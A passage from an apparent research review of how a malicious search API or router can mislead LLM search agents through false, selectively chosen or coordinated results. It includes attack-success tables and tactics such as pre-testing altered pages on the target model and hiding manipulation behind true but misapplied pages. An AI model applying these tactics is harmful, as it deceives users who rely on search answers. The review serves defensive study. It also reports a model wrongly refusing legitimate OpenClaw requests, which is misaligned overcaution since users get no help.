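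Three differences may explain why GPT-5 did so much worse here than in SafeSearch, though no experiment separates them. First, the false articles were probably more convincing. Shah and Ozgur had theirs written to contradict the right answer in convincing detail, whereas Dong and colleagues did not ask for persuasive pages, and when they did in a side test, the attack's success rate rose. Second, GPT-5's training covered nothing about the invented worlds, but it helps the model judge what is plausible on the real web. Third, accuracy falls with any wrong answer, while an ASR counts only the one the attacker wanted. The harder test may be the more relevant one for an intermediary, because people use search agents mainly to find information the model didn't learn in training.

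### When searching again helps

In the table above, agents that could search repeatedly usually did better than agents that received one set of results. Dong and colleagues attribute this to cross-checking. Further searches bring in other sources, help settle conflicts, and make the answer less dependent on any single page.

The number of searches seems to matter more than the design. The researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini with budgets of three, six and nine searches, either leaving it free to stop early or forcing it to use them all. The ASRs, in percent, were:

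| Design | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, free to stop | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Tool calling, forced | 49.9 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
| Deep research, free to stop | 63.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| Deep research, forced | 59.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 |

A larger search budget did not help the tool-calling agent when it could stop early, presumably because it stopped before using the extra searches. Forcing it to make nine searches halved the attack's success rate, and the agent then did better than the deep research agent with the same budget.

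GPT-5-mini is an exception. The false page succeeded more than three times as often with deep research as with tool calling. One possible reason is that deep research gives each part of the question to a separate agent that runs a single search, which is the setting where GPT-5-mini handles the false page worst. The model that writes the final answer then works from those agents' reports.

The later searches in this test were all honest, so each one diluted the false page with clean results and gave the agent a chance to check it. An intermediary that handles every search could remove much of this benefit by repeating the false result each time. When Dong and colleagues forced the agent to search three times, the false page succeeded more often in the third search than in the first, since no honest search followed it. An intermediary can't be sure which search will be the last, but a router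 that sees the whole trajectory could often guess.

Searching again helps only if the agent does it when sources disagree. In the *Synthetic Web* runs, GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 tool calls with honest results and 6.61 with the false article at the top, so the conflict barely changed the number of calls it made. A long search was not always enough either. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 calls to work out a timeline of regulations and still put the events in the wrong order.

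### Which false results get through

Misinformation was the most successful of the five kinds of risk in SafeSearch. In the search workflow, GPT-5 produced the bad outcome in 35.6 percent of misinformation cases but only 5.0 percent of prompt injection cases. With tool calling, the injections never worked on it. A model can spot an injection by its form, but it has to compare a false claim with other information to judge it.

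An agent sometimes has nothing to compare an altered response with. One of the misinformation questions is about the evidence linking a new migraine drug called Neurozap to liver damage. The drug appears to be invented, so the honest results probably don't cover it, and the false page may be the only source on the subject. The benchmark also dates its false pages after the models' training, so a model can't rely on memory. The model should respond that one unsupported page is not enough, but that is difficult for a system designed to answer questions. An intermediary could exploit this by altering results only on unfamiliar subjects.

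The wording of a false result also affects whether a model accepts it. Zhan and colleagues, who proposed the man-in-the-tool adversary, gave five models from 2024 false search results, written by Gemini 2.5 in three styles, and had them judge 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset. A neutral news-agency style led to wrong verdicts 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent for a formal style full of citations and 36.9 percent for hedged rumour. The researchers suggest that training has taught models to distrust overtly persuasive text but not plain statements. In one example, a dry sentence about New Zealand's abortion law, with no detail that sounded false, led GPT-4o to accept a false claim about the law with high confidence. The neutral style is also the least conspicuous of the three, because search snippets are normally short and flat.

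In the same study, Zhan and colleagues varied how many of the ten retrieved passages were false. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to give one.

| Model | None false | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 37.3 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0 | 29.3 | 43.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4 | 33.3 | 58.7 | 55.3 |
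| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 66.2 |
| All runs | 7.9 | 40.2 | 55.8 | 57.9 |

Overall, one false passage did about two-thirds as much damage as five, so an intermediary that can only append results could get most of the effect by adding one. Qwen2.5 raises the average and lost many runs to API errors, but the rates without it would follow a similar pattern, at about 34, 52 and 54 percent. Only DeepSeek-V3's error rate kept climbing steeply. The proxy in this experiment intercepts every tool call, so an agent that searched twice could receive false passages twice. The figures may therefore be somewhat higher than a single altered response would produce.

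A false result's position in the list seems to matter less than its presence. In the search workflow with GPT-4.1-mini, Dong and colleagues found success rates of 94.6 percent with the false page first, 90.1 percent in the middle and 90.5 percent at the end. Rates this high leave little room for a difference, but Chen and colleagues also found that rank had little effect. Shah and Ozgur suspect that their models put too much trust in the top result, but they tested no other position. They could be right about their own set-up, since their agents saw only snippets at first and had to choose which articles to open.

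The number of honest results beside the false page had a clearer effect. In SafeSearch, the false page succeeded more often when the search tool returned fewer results. A publisher can't control how many results the agent sees, but a search API can, and a short list would not look suspicious.

### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models handle false passages better, though the improvement is uneven. Zhan and colleagues repeated their hardest condition, with five of ten passages false, on five newer models. These models gave wrong verdicts 42.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 58.4 percent for the 2024 group. The rates were 26.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39.1 for GPT-5.2, 46.5 for Qwen3.5, 48.1 for Kimi-K2.5 and 52.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, with 81 to 99 valid runs each. They did not repeat the condition with one false passage, which is closer to what a cautious intermediary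 would do.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also the model with the 0 percent attack success rate in Chen and colleagues' tests, which used recommendation questions and altered fewer results. A model can look immune in one test and go wrong a quarter of the time in another, so a single low score is weak grounds for trusting it.

Dong and colleagues tried to find out why GPT-5-mini did so much better than older models. More reasoning effort alone made no clear difference. They then had another model read the summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning in 842 runs of the search workflow. The paper seems to misreport how much it helped to reflect on the search results. It says the false page succeeded in 151 of the 178 runs whose summaries showed no such reflection, but two other counts of the same 842 runs contain only 150 successes altogether. Swapping two numbers in the first count makes all three agree. The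 success rates then become 19 percent with reflection and 15 percent without, so reflection no longer looks like a powerful defence. Discussing how credible the sources were does seem to go with safety. The false page succeeded in 15 percent of runs where the summary did this and in 35 percent where it did not. This is only a correlation, as easier cases may also be more likely to prompt such a discussion.

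Attackers can adapt to better models by testing their pages first. From 300 candidate advertising cases, Dong and colleagues selected 27 whose pages fooled GPT-5-mini at minimal reasoning effort. At normal reasoning effort, these pages still fooled the same model 30.9 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent for 108 cases that had fooled only Qwen3-8B. The sample is small, but the method takes little effort. A router's operator can see which model it is serving and could test altered responses on that model before altering any real ones.

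### Misleading an agent with true results

An intermediary can also steer an agent without giving it anything false, by choosing which genuine items it sees. Usman (2026) tested this in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, using 100 short posts about office and remote work written by a language model. The posts give opinions, such as that a shared office helps people solve problems together, so nobody could mark them true or false. He balanced the two sides for how strong the opinions were and how heated the language was.

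In the main test, Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, read 50 posts in batches of five and then chose a company policy. When 40 posts favoured the office and 10 were neutral, it chose a hybrid policy in 34 of 50 runs and remote work in the rest. With a balanced set, or one that favoured remote work, it chose remote work all 50 times. When Usman changed only the order of the posts, it made almost no difference. A second model, Gemma 4, chose the hybrid policy every time, whatever it read.

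So the selection mattered for one model and the order for neither, as one might expect when a model reads everything it receives.

One search returns far fewer than 50 posts, but Usman also tested sets of five. He gave seven open-weight models, mostly small ones, five posts from one side or the other, then asked them to make six decisions scored from 0 (office) to 2 (remote). The average gap between the two versions ranged from 0.06 points for the most resistant model to 0.68 for the two most susceptible. With 45 documents in a single dossier, the gap ranged from 0.11 to 1.02.

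He ran the same comparison on three versions of GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex agent, the newest models in any of these experiments. After 45 documents, none of the 18 combinations of model and decision showed a statistically significant effect after he corrected for the number of tests, and the biggest gap was 0.40 points. Five documents sometimes moved these agents more. For example, on how to judge employees' performance, the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.70 after five documents and 0.40 after 45. Short one-sided lists may therefore be riskier than long ones for strong models, but this was one topic with 20 repetitions, and the agents could not search for more documents.

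These results are harder to interpret than those with false pages because, as Usman himself points out, an agent that reads good arguments for one side should move towards it. The agent's error is to treat the posts as a fair sample when someone has chosen them.

Small changes of wording might suppress a true claim without contradicting it. Zhan and colleagues wrote pairs of claims that differed only in how confident they sounded, for example "results suggest" against "results prove". The models rejected 14.5 percent of the hedged true claims and 6.8 percent of the confident ones. If this held up, a search API could weaken a true claim about a rival's safety record by adding "may" to the snippet. But the evidence is thin, since these percentages represent roughly ten errors against five across all the models.

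A passage can also be true but answer a different question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026; not the WARP group) gives the example of an agent asked to name the official winner of Best Picture. The agent finds an accurate document about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and gives that film as its answer.

To test this, the researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and changed each one slightly to give it a different answer. They wrote accurate documents about the changed question and mixed them into the search results for the original. Then they compared three agents with and without these documents. They ran every question three times in each condition. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average over the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The average drop was 8.9 points for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for search,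 8.5 for GPT-5 mini and 0.3 for Gemini 3 Flash.

The largest drop was on the xbench benchmark, where Tongyi's accuracy fell from 69.3 to 52.0 percent. Tongyi gave the answer to the changed question in 27 percent of runs. Gemini's small average change includes a gain of 9.3 points on one benchmark, where it used the neighbouring answer as a clue. On xbench, the accurate but misleading snippets reached both Tongyi and Gemini in all 100 runs examined. Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs and Gemini in 2, which may partly explain why Gemini did better.

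In these main tests, the misleading documents could appear in response to every query. A smaller test placed them at the top of only one response per run. Tongyi gave the neighbouring answer to 9 of 100 questions when the altered response came early, 10 when it came in the middle and 15 when it came late. The higher figure for late responses fits Dong and colleagues' results with false pages, although a gap of six answers could be chance. Tongyi might also have given some of these wrong answers without any interference. A single altered response containing only true statements probably misleads this agent about one time in ten, far less often than a false page misleads a weak model.

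### Why fact-checking misses it

This kind of attack is weaker but harder to detect. Suppose a parent asks an agent about two current car seats, and the search API returns the crash-test laboratory's genuine page for last year's version of one of them. Every figure on the page is correct, and anyone who fetches the same address by another route will get the same text. A fact-checker could approve every line of the agent's sources, because the error lies in applying last year's results to this year's seat.

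An intermediary is well placed to exploit this because it reads the query and knows which detail has to be different. A search API may be able to return a genuine page from its index instead of writing one. A publisher could also post an accurate page about the old seat, but could not keep the page about the new one out of the results. If somebody complains, the search company can call it a ranking error, which honest search services often make. *Lazy Grounding* used documents written for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often a suitable page already exists.

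It would be useful to check whether a passage answers the exact question, as well as whether it is true. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's conditions fixed and to state what each piece of evidence supports. This cut the share of neighbouring answers from 20.7 to 14.3 percent. Such a check would do little against one-sided selection, since every post in Usman's sets was relevant to the question. Usman tried warning the models that an untrusted ranking system might have favoured one side, but the warning could not identify what might be missing. The average gap shrank by 0.025 points, which could easily be chance.

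## How one controlled result per query can change a conclusion

In most of the experiments above, the false page arrived once and honest results followed it. An intermediary can instead add a controlled result to every response, including the responses to searches that the agent runs to check what it found earlier. The argument that this does far more harm than a single bad page has four premises:

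1. Search agents cross-check. When they find a claim, they search again and compare sources.
2. Cross-checking dilutes a single bad page, because the later searches bring in honest results.
3. An intermediary answers the later searches too, so it can put a supporting result in each of them.
4. The agent sees several sources that agree and takes them for independent ones, although one author wrote them all.

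Luo and colleagues attribute this reasoning to *Breadcrumbing Search Agents* (Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes two attacks based on it. The premises of the reasoning hold much better for some agents than for others.

### How often agents cross-check

Some agents hardly search again after their first query. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 1.36 searches per case for GPT-5.4-mini, 2.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.90 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.4-mini must often answer after a single search, and in those cases an intermediary gains nothing from being able to alter later results.

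An agent can also search again without checking the product it recommends. *EcoGEO* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would recommend a product that does not exist, and recorded how often they searched for it by name after their first round of searching. When the search tool kept returning the same page about the product, agents searched for it by name in 7 to 21 percent of runs and recommended it in 36 to 61 percent, depending on the model and the set of questions. So, depending on the setting, at least 16 to 46 percent of runs ended with a recommendation for a product the agent had never looked up by name, though it had sometimes opened the page.

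### The dilution arithmetic

Suppose an agent makes eight searches and gets ten honest results from each. If someone plants one page in one response, that page is 1 of the 81 results the agent receives, or 1.2 percent. If an intermediary that can only append results adds one controlled result to every response, it supplies 8 of 88, or 9.1 percent.

More generally, let the agent make T searches with m honest results each. The two shares are:

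one planted page: 1 / (mT + 1)

one controlled result per query: T / (mT + T) = 1 / (m + 1)

T cancels out of the second formula. Every extra search shrinks the share of a single planted page, but the intermediary's share stays the same however long the agent works. With ten honest results per search, the shares in percent are:

| Searches | One planted page | One controlled result per query |
|---|---|---|
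| 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 9.1 |

For this reason, Luo and colleagues recommend measuring an attacker's strength by the number of entries it can add per round rather than in total. The attacker's share also depends on how many results the agent gets. One extra result makes up 16.7 percent of what the agent sees with DeepSeek's chat service, which gets about 5 results per query, and 6.7 percent with ChatGPT, which gets 14. Real searches also return overlapping results, which can raise the share. If half of the 80 honest entries repeated pages the agent had already seen, eight different controlled results would make up 8 of 48 distinct pages, or 16.7 percent.

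There is decent evidence that dilution protects agents when the later results are honest. Dong and colleagues halved the success rate of a false page by forcing an agent to make nine searches. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* compared models that could search and open pages with models that received all the documents at once. The searching agents ended up recommending invented brands much less often, but they weren't consistently better at recognising the false evidence. They may have found enough other products to leave the invented one out without noticing anything wrong with it. If so, their resistance depended on what the later searches returned, which an intermediary controls.

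In Salesforce's experiment, by contrast, the false document worked about as well early as late, and honest results did little to weaken its effect. But honest results can weaken a false claim only if they are relevant to it, and those agents rarely found the right answer even without the document.

### Why 9 percent can be enough

If an agent took a vote among all 88 entries, the 80 honest ones would win easily, but most of those have nothing to do with the disputed claim. In the parent's question about car seats, suppose only 3 of the 80 honest entries give a crash-test score for the seat the attacker wants to discredit. One planted page would then be 1 of 4 relevant entries, while eight controlled results would be 8 of 11, giving the intermediary a large majority without removing anything.

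No honest search result is relevant to a made-up product, so the attacker supplies all the evidence whether they control one page or eight. Extra pages can help the attacker only by making the claim more believable, and how much they should do so depends on whether the sources are independent.

Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 20 that a seat is unsafe, or about 5 percent, and a source is five times as likely to report a defect when there is one as when there isn't. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which raises them to 125 to 20, or 86 percent. If two of the reports copy the third, the odds rise only to 5 to 20, or 20 percent. If an attacker would have written all three whether or not the seat was safe, they provide no evidence and the probability should stay at about 5 percent. An agent that treats the attacker's reports as independent will instead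 raise it to 86 percent.

False corroboration is agreement between sources that look independent but have one author. An intermediary can produce it with coordinated evidence, meaning controlled results in different responses that support one another. For example, an agent researching a car searches for crash tests, and the honest results come back with a safety blog that reports a defect. The agent then searches for recalls and gets a forum thread that mentions the same defect. When it looks up the defect, it gets what appears to be a news story. Each response looks normal, with one unfamiliar site in a list of eleven.

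Publishers can do this too. According to *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, investigators for a televised consumer report in March 2026 invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. The investigators had to get those pages into search results, whereas an intermediary can write the next supporting page after seeing the query.

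### Breadcrumbing

Li and colleagues give the attacker only the powers of an append-only intermediary, with one controlled result per query. Their abstract reports two methods, tested on part of SafeSearch:

| Method | ASR (percent) | MaxN ASR (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority-Chain Hijack | 55.9 | 83.3 |
| Automatic refinement from execution traces, best setting | 71.4 | 95.0 |

Luo and colleagues describe the attack as coordinating evidence across the whole trajectory. The name Authority-Chain Hijack suggests that the controlled results lend one another authority. The refinement method automatically improves the attack using execution traces, which are records of what an agent searched for, read and answered. A router could collect traces from its own traffic, and a search company could get them by running a copy of a popular agent.

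MaxN ASR most likely means the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. *The Show-Up Attack* (2026), a study of malicious agents inside multi-agent systems, defines the same kind of measure under the name ASR@N. With N = 1 it is the ordinary average success rate, and it can only rise as N grows. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the formula for independent attempts that each succeed with probability p:

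P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

An attack with a 1 percent chance of working on each attempt has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

The formula helps interpret the figures for Authority-Chain Hijack. If every case had the same 55.9 percent chance of success, two attempts would give 80.6 percent and three would give 91.4 percent. The reported 83.3 percent lies between them. Variation between cases can only lower the expected figure, so N was probably at least three, and the attack repeatedly failed on some cases. On this reading, the attack never worked in about one case in six, and refinement reduced that share to one in twenty.

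ASR is the relevant number for a parent who asks once. MaxN ASR matters more when many customers of one search API ask similar questions and the attacker needs to fool only one of them, or when one user asks repeatedly and acts on the first alarming answer.

An attack that can add only one result per query and still succeeds more than half the time is a serious threat to the agents tested. However, SafeSearch keeps only cases in which a false page had already fooled a small model, which probably raises all its rates. The four percentages also don't show how much of the success came from coordination, because repeating a single persuasive page in every response might have worked nearly as well.

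Automatic refinement doesn't necessarily favour coordinated documents either. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026) describes a system that evolves attacks on search agents and had kept ten strategies after three rounds. One builds a series of connected false documents, while another uses a single document that imitates an official registry entry to discourage the agent from comparing sources.

### What coordination adds

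Chen and colleagues tested the effects of repetition and of agreement between sources separately on Gemini 3 Flash. They put one, two or three controlled results into a list of ten. When these were copies of one institutional source, the success rate stayed roughly flat. When they were different sources that backed the same product, the rate rose from 39 percent with one result to 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. A single result therefore achieved about half the success rate of three agreeing sources.

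The main experiment used three attacks that rely on trust. The first forges an authoritative source. The second presents three sources of different types, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, that agree without citing each other. The third, the citation chain, uses a review that cites a forged authority and a forum post that cites both. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for some of the 13 models. The last column also includes three attacks that used hidden text or misleading snippets and almost never worked.

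| Model | Forged authority | Three agreeing sources | Citation chain | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 29.5 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 31.4 |
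| Average of all 13 | 14.2 | 24.8 | 37.2 | 13.4 |

On all ten models outside the Gemini family, the citation chain worked at least as well as the three sources that didn't cite each other, even though anyone who follows the citations will see that everything goes back to one source. On Kimi, the attack's success rate was 2.3 percent with the separate sources and 29.5 percent with the chain. The forged authority at the head of the chain probably explains part of the chain's success, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the citations. Still, these models clearly did not treat visible dependence between sources as a reason for doubt.

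These attacks put all three sources into one response and delete the top three honest results. An append-only intermediary could do neither, so it would have to spread its sources over several searches. Ye and colleagues' experiment is closer to that situation.

The agents could make up to five searches and open up to five pages. The first search returned nine real Google results and one controlled result, always in fifth place. Later searches followed the same pattern, using the controlled page that best matched the new query. But if an agent tried to check the invented product by searching for its name, the tool returned only the attacker's own pages, because nothing else on the web mentioned it.

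Ye and colleagues compared several ways of filling the controlled slot. The simplest showed the same official-style page every time. Another drew on six separately written pages in different styles, such as a review, a news report and a forum thread. Their own method, TRACE, adds an entry page that looks like a buying guide, links the pages to one another and keeps the product's details consistent. The table shows the percentage of final answers that recommended the product, separately for 64 questions from SafeSearch and 121 from an e-commerce dataset.

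| Model and questions | Same page each time | Six separate pages | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SafeSearch | 35.9 | 39.1 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.1, e-commerce | 56.2 | 61.2 | 71.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SafeSearch | 40.6 | 48.4 | 56.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, e-commerce | 52.9 | 58.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, SafeSearch | 39.1 | 60.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, e-commerce | 61.2 | 70.2 | 74.4 |

Averaged over the six rows, the rate is 48 percent for one page repeated, 56 percent for different pages and 68 percent for coordinated pages, so repetition alone is enough to reach most of the coordinated rate. On the SafeSearch questions, using separate pages barely changed the rate for GPT-5.1 but accounted for most of the gain for Qwen. Ye and colleagues report no repeated runs or significance tests. Chance could explain the gaps of about 8 points for Claude on those questions, which amount to five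 questions each, but not the jump from 39.1 to 67.2 percent for GPT-5.1.

TRACE's advantage comes only partly from corroboration. Getting the agent to open a well-chosen page also seems to matter a great deal, and an intermediary that writes its own titles and snippets has good control over that. On the SafeSearch questions, GPT-5.1 opened the buying guide during its first round in 42.2 percent of runs, compared with 14.1 percent for the plain official page. When Ye and colleagues forced the agent to open the guide first, it recommended the product 76.6 percent of the time without the links and 89.1 percent with them. The success rate also rose with the number of supporting pages, from 45.3 percent with one to 50.0 percent with three and 67.2 percent with six.

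Getting an agent to recommend an extra product is also easier than getting it to reject a fact. The invented product can join a list of real ones without contradicting any of them, and Ye and colleagues count the attack as a success even if the product isn't listed first. These rates would probably be lower for a claim that honest sources dispute.

The hierarchical poisoning study tested whether agents can tell that corroboration is fake. It kept the invented brand, the false claim and the number of false pages fixed, and changed only the presentation. At the first level, a personal or community post asserts the claim. At the second, the claim appears in a guide, ranking or review. At the third, the page adds supporting signals such as ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback. The ten agents, each from a different model family, became worse at recognising the false evidence as it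 grew more plausible and seemed better corroborated, which the study calls the corroboration trap.

The result fits the argument, but corroboration isn't the only thing that differs between the levels. Pages at the third level look more official, so some of the decline may come from apparent authority, as in Chen and colleagues' citation chain. The false pages also had to compete with 72,039 clean ones for a place in the results, so the study tests a publisher's attack and doesn't show what one guaranteed result per query would do. In the same study, a prompt urging caution led agents to verify more, but they seldom dropped a claim they had already accepted.

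### Models that resist

Chen and colleagues tested each model on 44 questions under six attacks and one honest condition, for 308 cases per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the attacker's choice in none of its 264 attack cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in two. Coordinated evidence misleads many search agents, some very often, but it almost never misled these two in this test. A rate from a study of one or a few models, such as the 55.9 percent for Breadcrumbing, therefore cannot stand for search agents as a class.

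Zero successes in 44 questions does not rule out a low success rate. If the true rate for one of these attacks were 2 percent, there would still be about a 41 percent chance of seeing no successes. Chen and colleagues also used the same false texts on every model and did not adapt them to the ones that resisted. Li and colleagues' refinement method gained more than 15 points over their first attack, so a fixed attack is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could do.

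How a model resists also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the controlled results as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining clean sources. That is the right response to false corroboration, but the three controlled sources arrived together in one list, where coordination is easiest to see. It is unknown whether Claude would detect it if the sources arrived one per response over eight searches. GPT-5.4-mini searched so little that it seems to have relied mainly on knowledge from its training, which protects it only on familiar subjects. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched far more than the other two and was misled more often, so the number of cross-checks doesn't predict safety across models.

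A smaller test by Chen and colleagues shows that a near-zero attack success rate in one test may not hold in another. They asked which skill (an add-on that gives an agent new abilities) to install for a task such as payroll or trading, and supplied three sources that agreed on a skill that doesn't exist. On OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, GPT-5.4-mini recommended the false skill in all 10 cases and gave the exact command to install it. The same kind of attack had fooled it in 1 of 44 cases in the main test. On a matched set of 18 cases across three platforms, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted the false skill 16 times.

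Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the false skills, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten OpenClaw cases when the search results were honest. In eight of them, it wrongly rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of using one of its skills. It did not do this in small tests with another agent platform and with ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. These refusals count as successful resistance under the attack success rate (ASR), although the user gets no help.

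A low ASR can also hide smaller changes. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0, for the honest reference answer, to 1, for the attacker's goal. In 15.0 percent of the runs where the citation chain failed to win a recommendation, the answer still scored at least 0.3 points higher than in the honest run. Some of these shifts are ordinary variation, but the figure for hidden instructions, which hardly ever worked, was only 2.5 percent. A shift of this size may be enough for an intermediary that wants to make a rival's car seat look slightly worse.

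### Why the rates cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up Breadcrumbing's 71.4 percent, TRACE's 75.0 and Chen and colleagues' 31.4 and conclude that TRACE is the strongest attack. The studies gave their attackers different powers and counted different things:

| Study | What the attacker supplied | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Breadcrumbing | One added result per query | The attacker's goal in a SafeSearch case |
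| Ye and colleagues | One result in ten, or the attacker's own pages when the agent searched for the product by name | The answer recommends an invented product |
| Chen and colleagues | One or three of the top results, in place of honest ones, for searches on the topic | The answer recommends the attacker's product or service |
| *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* | 770 false pages among 72,039 clean ones, with no guaranteed placement | The answer presents an invented brand favourably, counting only runs in which the agent saw it |

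The last row shows how much the denominator matters. If an agent saw the false brand in half of its runs and endorsed it in 40 percent of those, the study would report 40 percent, but the rate across all runs would be 20 percent. The higher figure is more useful for an intermediary, which can make sure that the agent sees the brand.

Results reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. Breadcrumbing and TRACE both report results on SafeSearch, but Ye and colleagues kept only the 64 questions that ask for a recommendation and gave each one a new, invented product. Such choices can change a model's results considerably. In Dong and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of any model, 4.6 percent when it wrote its own queries. In Ye and colleagues' version, it recommended the invented product in 40.6 percent of cases even when the tool repeated one plain page.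 Ye and colleagues' agents saw the page in every search instead of only the first, and they were being led to a harmless product suggestion, which a careful model has less reason to resist.

The way repeated attempts are counted can raise or lower an attack's reported success rate. MaxN ASR counts a case as a success if any of N attempts works, which raises the rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of attempts to get around chatbots' safety rules, describes how a stricter threshold over repeated evaluations filters out lucky successes and can sharply lower the reported rate for the same attack. Averaging over attacks can also hide a high rate for one of them. Gemini 3 Flash's 31.4 percent average includes three methods that rarely worked, while its rate for three agreeing sources alone is 72.7 percent.

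These problems are common. Luo and colleagues found more than ten incompatible measures of success in the 34 studies they reviewed, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that people routinely use ASRs to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another. Comparisons within a single study are much safer, because the model, the questions and the definition of success stay the same. Two such comparisons bear directly on coordination. Agreement between different sources raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 39 to 77 percent, and GPT-5.1's rate rose from 36 percent with one repeated page to 67 percent with TRACE. Both rates nearly doubled, but each result comes from one model, and both concern recommendations, where honest sources contained little that counted against the attacker's product.

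## How altered results change what the agent asks next and when it stops

In most of the experiments so far, the agent read a false claim and repeated it. Altered results can also do harm less directly, by changing what the agent searches for next. For example, if they lead an agent not to search for crash tests, it won't find them, even if the later results are unaltered.

With P′ₜ for the list that the agent receives at step t, its next query is roughly

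qₜ₊₁ = f(Q, P′₁, …, P′ₜ)

where Q is the user's question and f stands for the agent's decision about what to ask. The next honest list, Pₜ₊₁, depends on qₜ₊₁, so it depends on the earlier alterations too. Suppose a parent asks which of two car seats is safer, and the search API adds one result to its first response, claiming that the fabric of one seat gives off fumes. If the agent then searches for fumes, the API can return its ordinary results for that query. They will be about chemicals instead of crashes. Someone who later reran every query through another service would find one altered response, although the whole search had changed direction.

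An intermediary can use this loop to change the topic of a search or the criteria for comparing options, to prolong the search until the agent wastes or exhausts its budget, or to end it before the agent finds contrary evidence. There is good evidence that intermediaries can redirect or prolong a search, but much less that they can end one early.

### What agents normally do between searches

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests, grouped into 3.97 million sessions, that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search API for researchers, between June and December 2025. For a sample of sessions with two to ten queries, a language model labelled how each query differed from the one before it. A second model agreed with 95 percent of the labels it checked.

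| Change from one query to the next | Share of changes | Overlap between the two result lists | New query terms found in earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (another aspect of the topic) | 37% | 7% | 70% |
| Repetition (the same query or nearly so) | 32% | 78% | 21% |
| Narrowing | 22% | 23% | 78% |
| Broadening | 9% | 23% | 53% |

Ning and colleagues describe a "drill-down bias", but agents narrow the search in only about a fifth of query changes. They more often switch to a different query of similar scope or ask the same thing again, and they rarely broaden the search.

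The overlap figures are the number of documents that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct documents across the two. For two lists of ten, 78 percent means about nine shared results, and 7 percent means only one or two. When an agent repeats a query, an honest service returns mostly the same results, so a controlled result that keeps appearing looks normal, and repeating the query through the same service is a poor way to check it. When the agent explores a new aspect of the topic, nearly all the results are new, so a new controlled result doesn't stand out, and the agent has few earlier results on that aspect to compare it with.

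Overall, 54 percent of the new terms in a query had appeared in results from earlier in the session. This fits what Amani and colleagues found on commercial chat platforms, and it suggests that whoever writes the results has some influence over the next query. The figure doesn't measure that influence, because it counts any new term that appeared in an earlier result, even one the agent would have used anyway. An agent researching car seats, for example, might well think of "side impact" by itself. Ning and colleagues could not see the agents' prompts or reasoning, and they reconstructed the results by rerunning the logged queries.

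The loop also needs at least two searches, but 48 percent of the sessions had only one query. In the rest, 89 percent of the gaps between queries were under a minute, so probably no one was reviewing the queries as they were sent. The traffic came from only 558 network addresses, and the logs don't record whether the agents' answers were right.

### Steering the research plan

In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that altered results work by changing what the agent asks next. They attacked gpt-researcher, an open-source research agent that runs an initial search, uses the results to write a list of subtasks, searches for each one, and combines the findings into a report. For each of 25 questions, they wrote five false documents that argued step by step for a false conclusion.

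In principle, the attacker publishes false documents. In the main setting, the software added these to the real results for each subtask, ranked them all together, and kept only as many as the real search had returned. A false document therefore had to displace a genuine one to reach the model.

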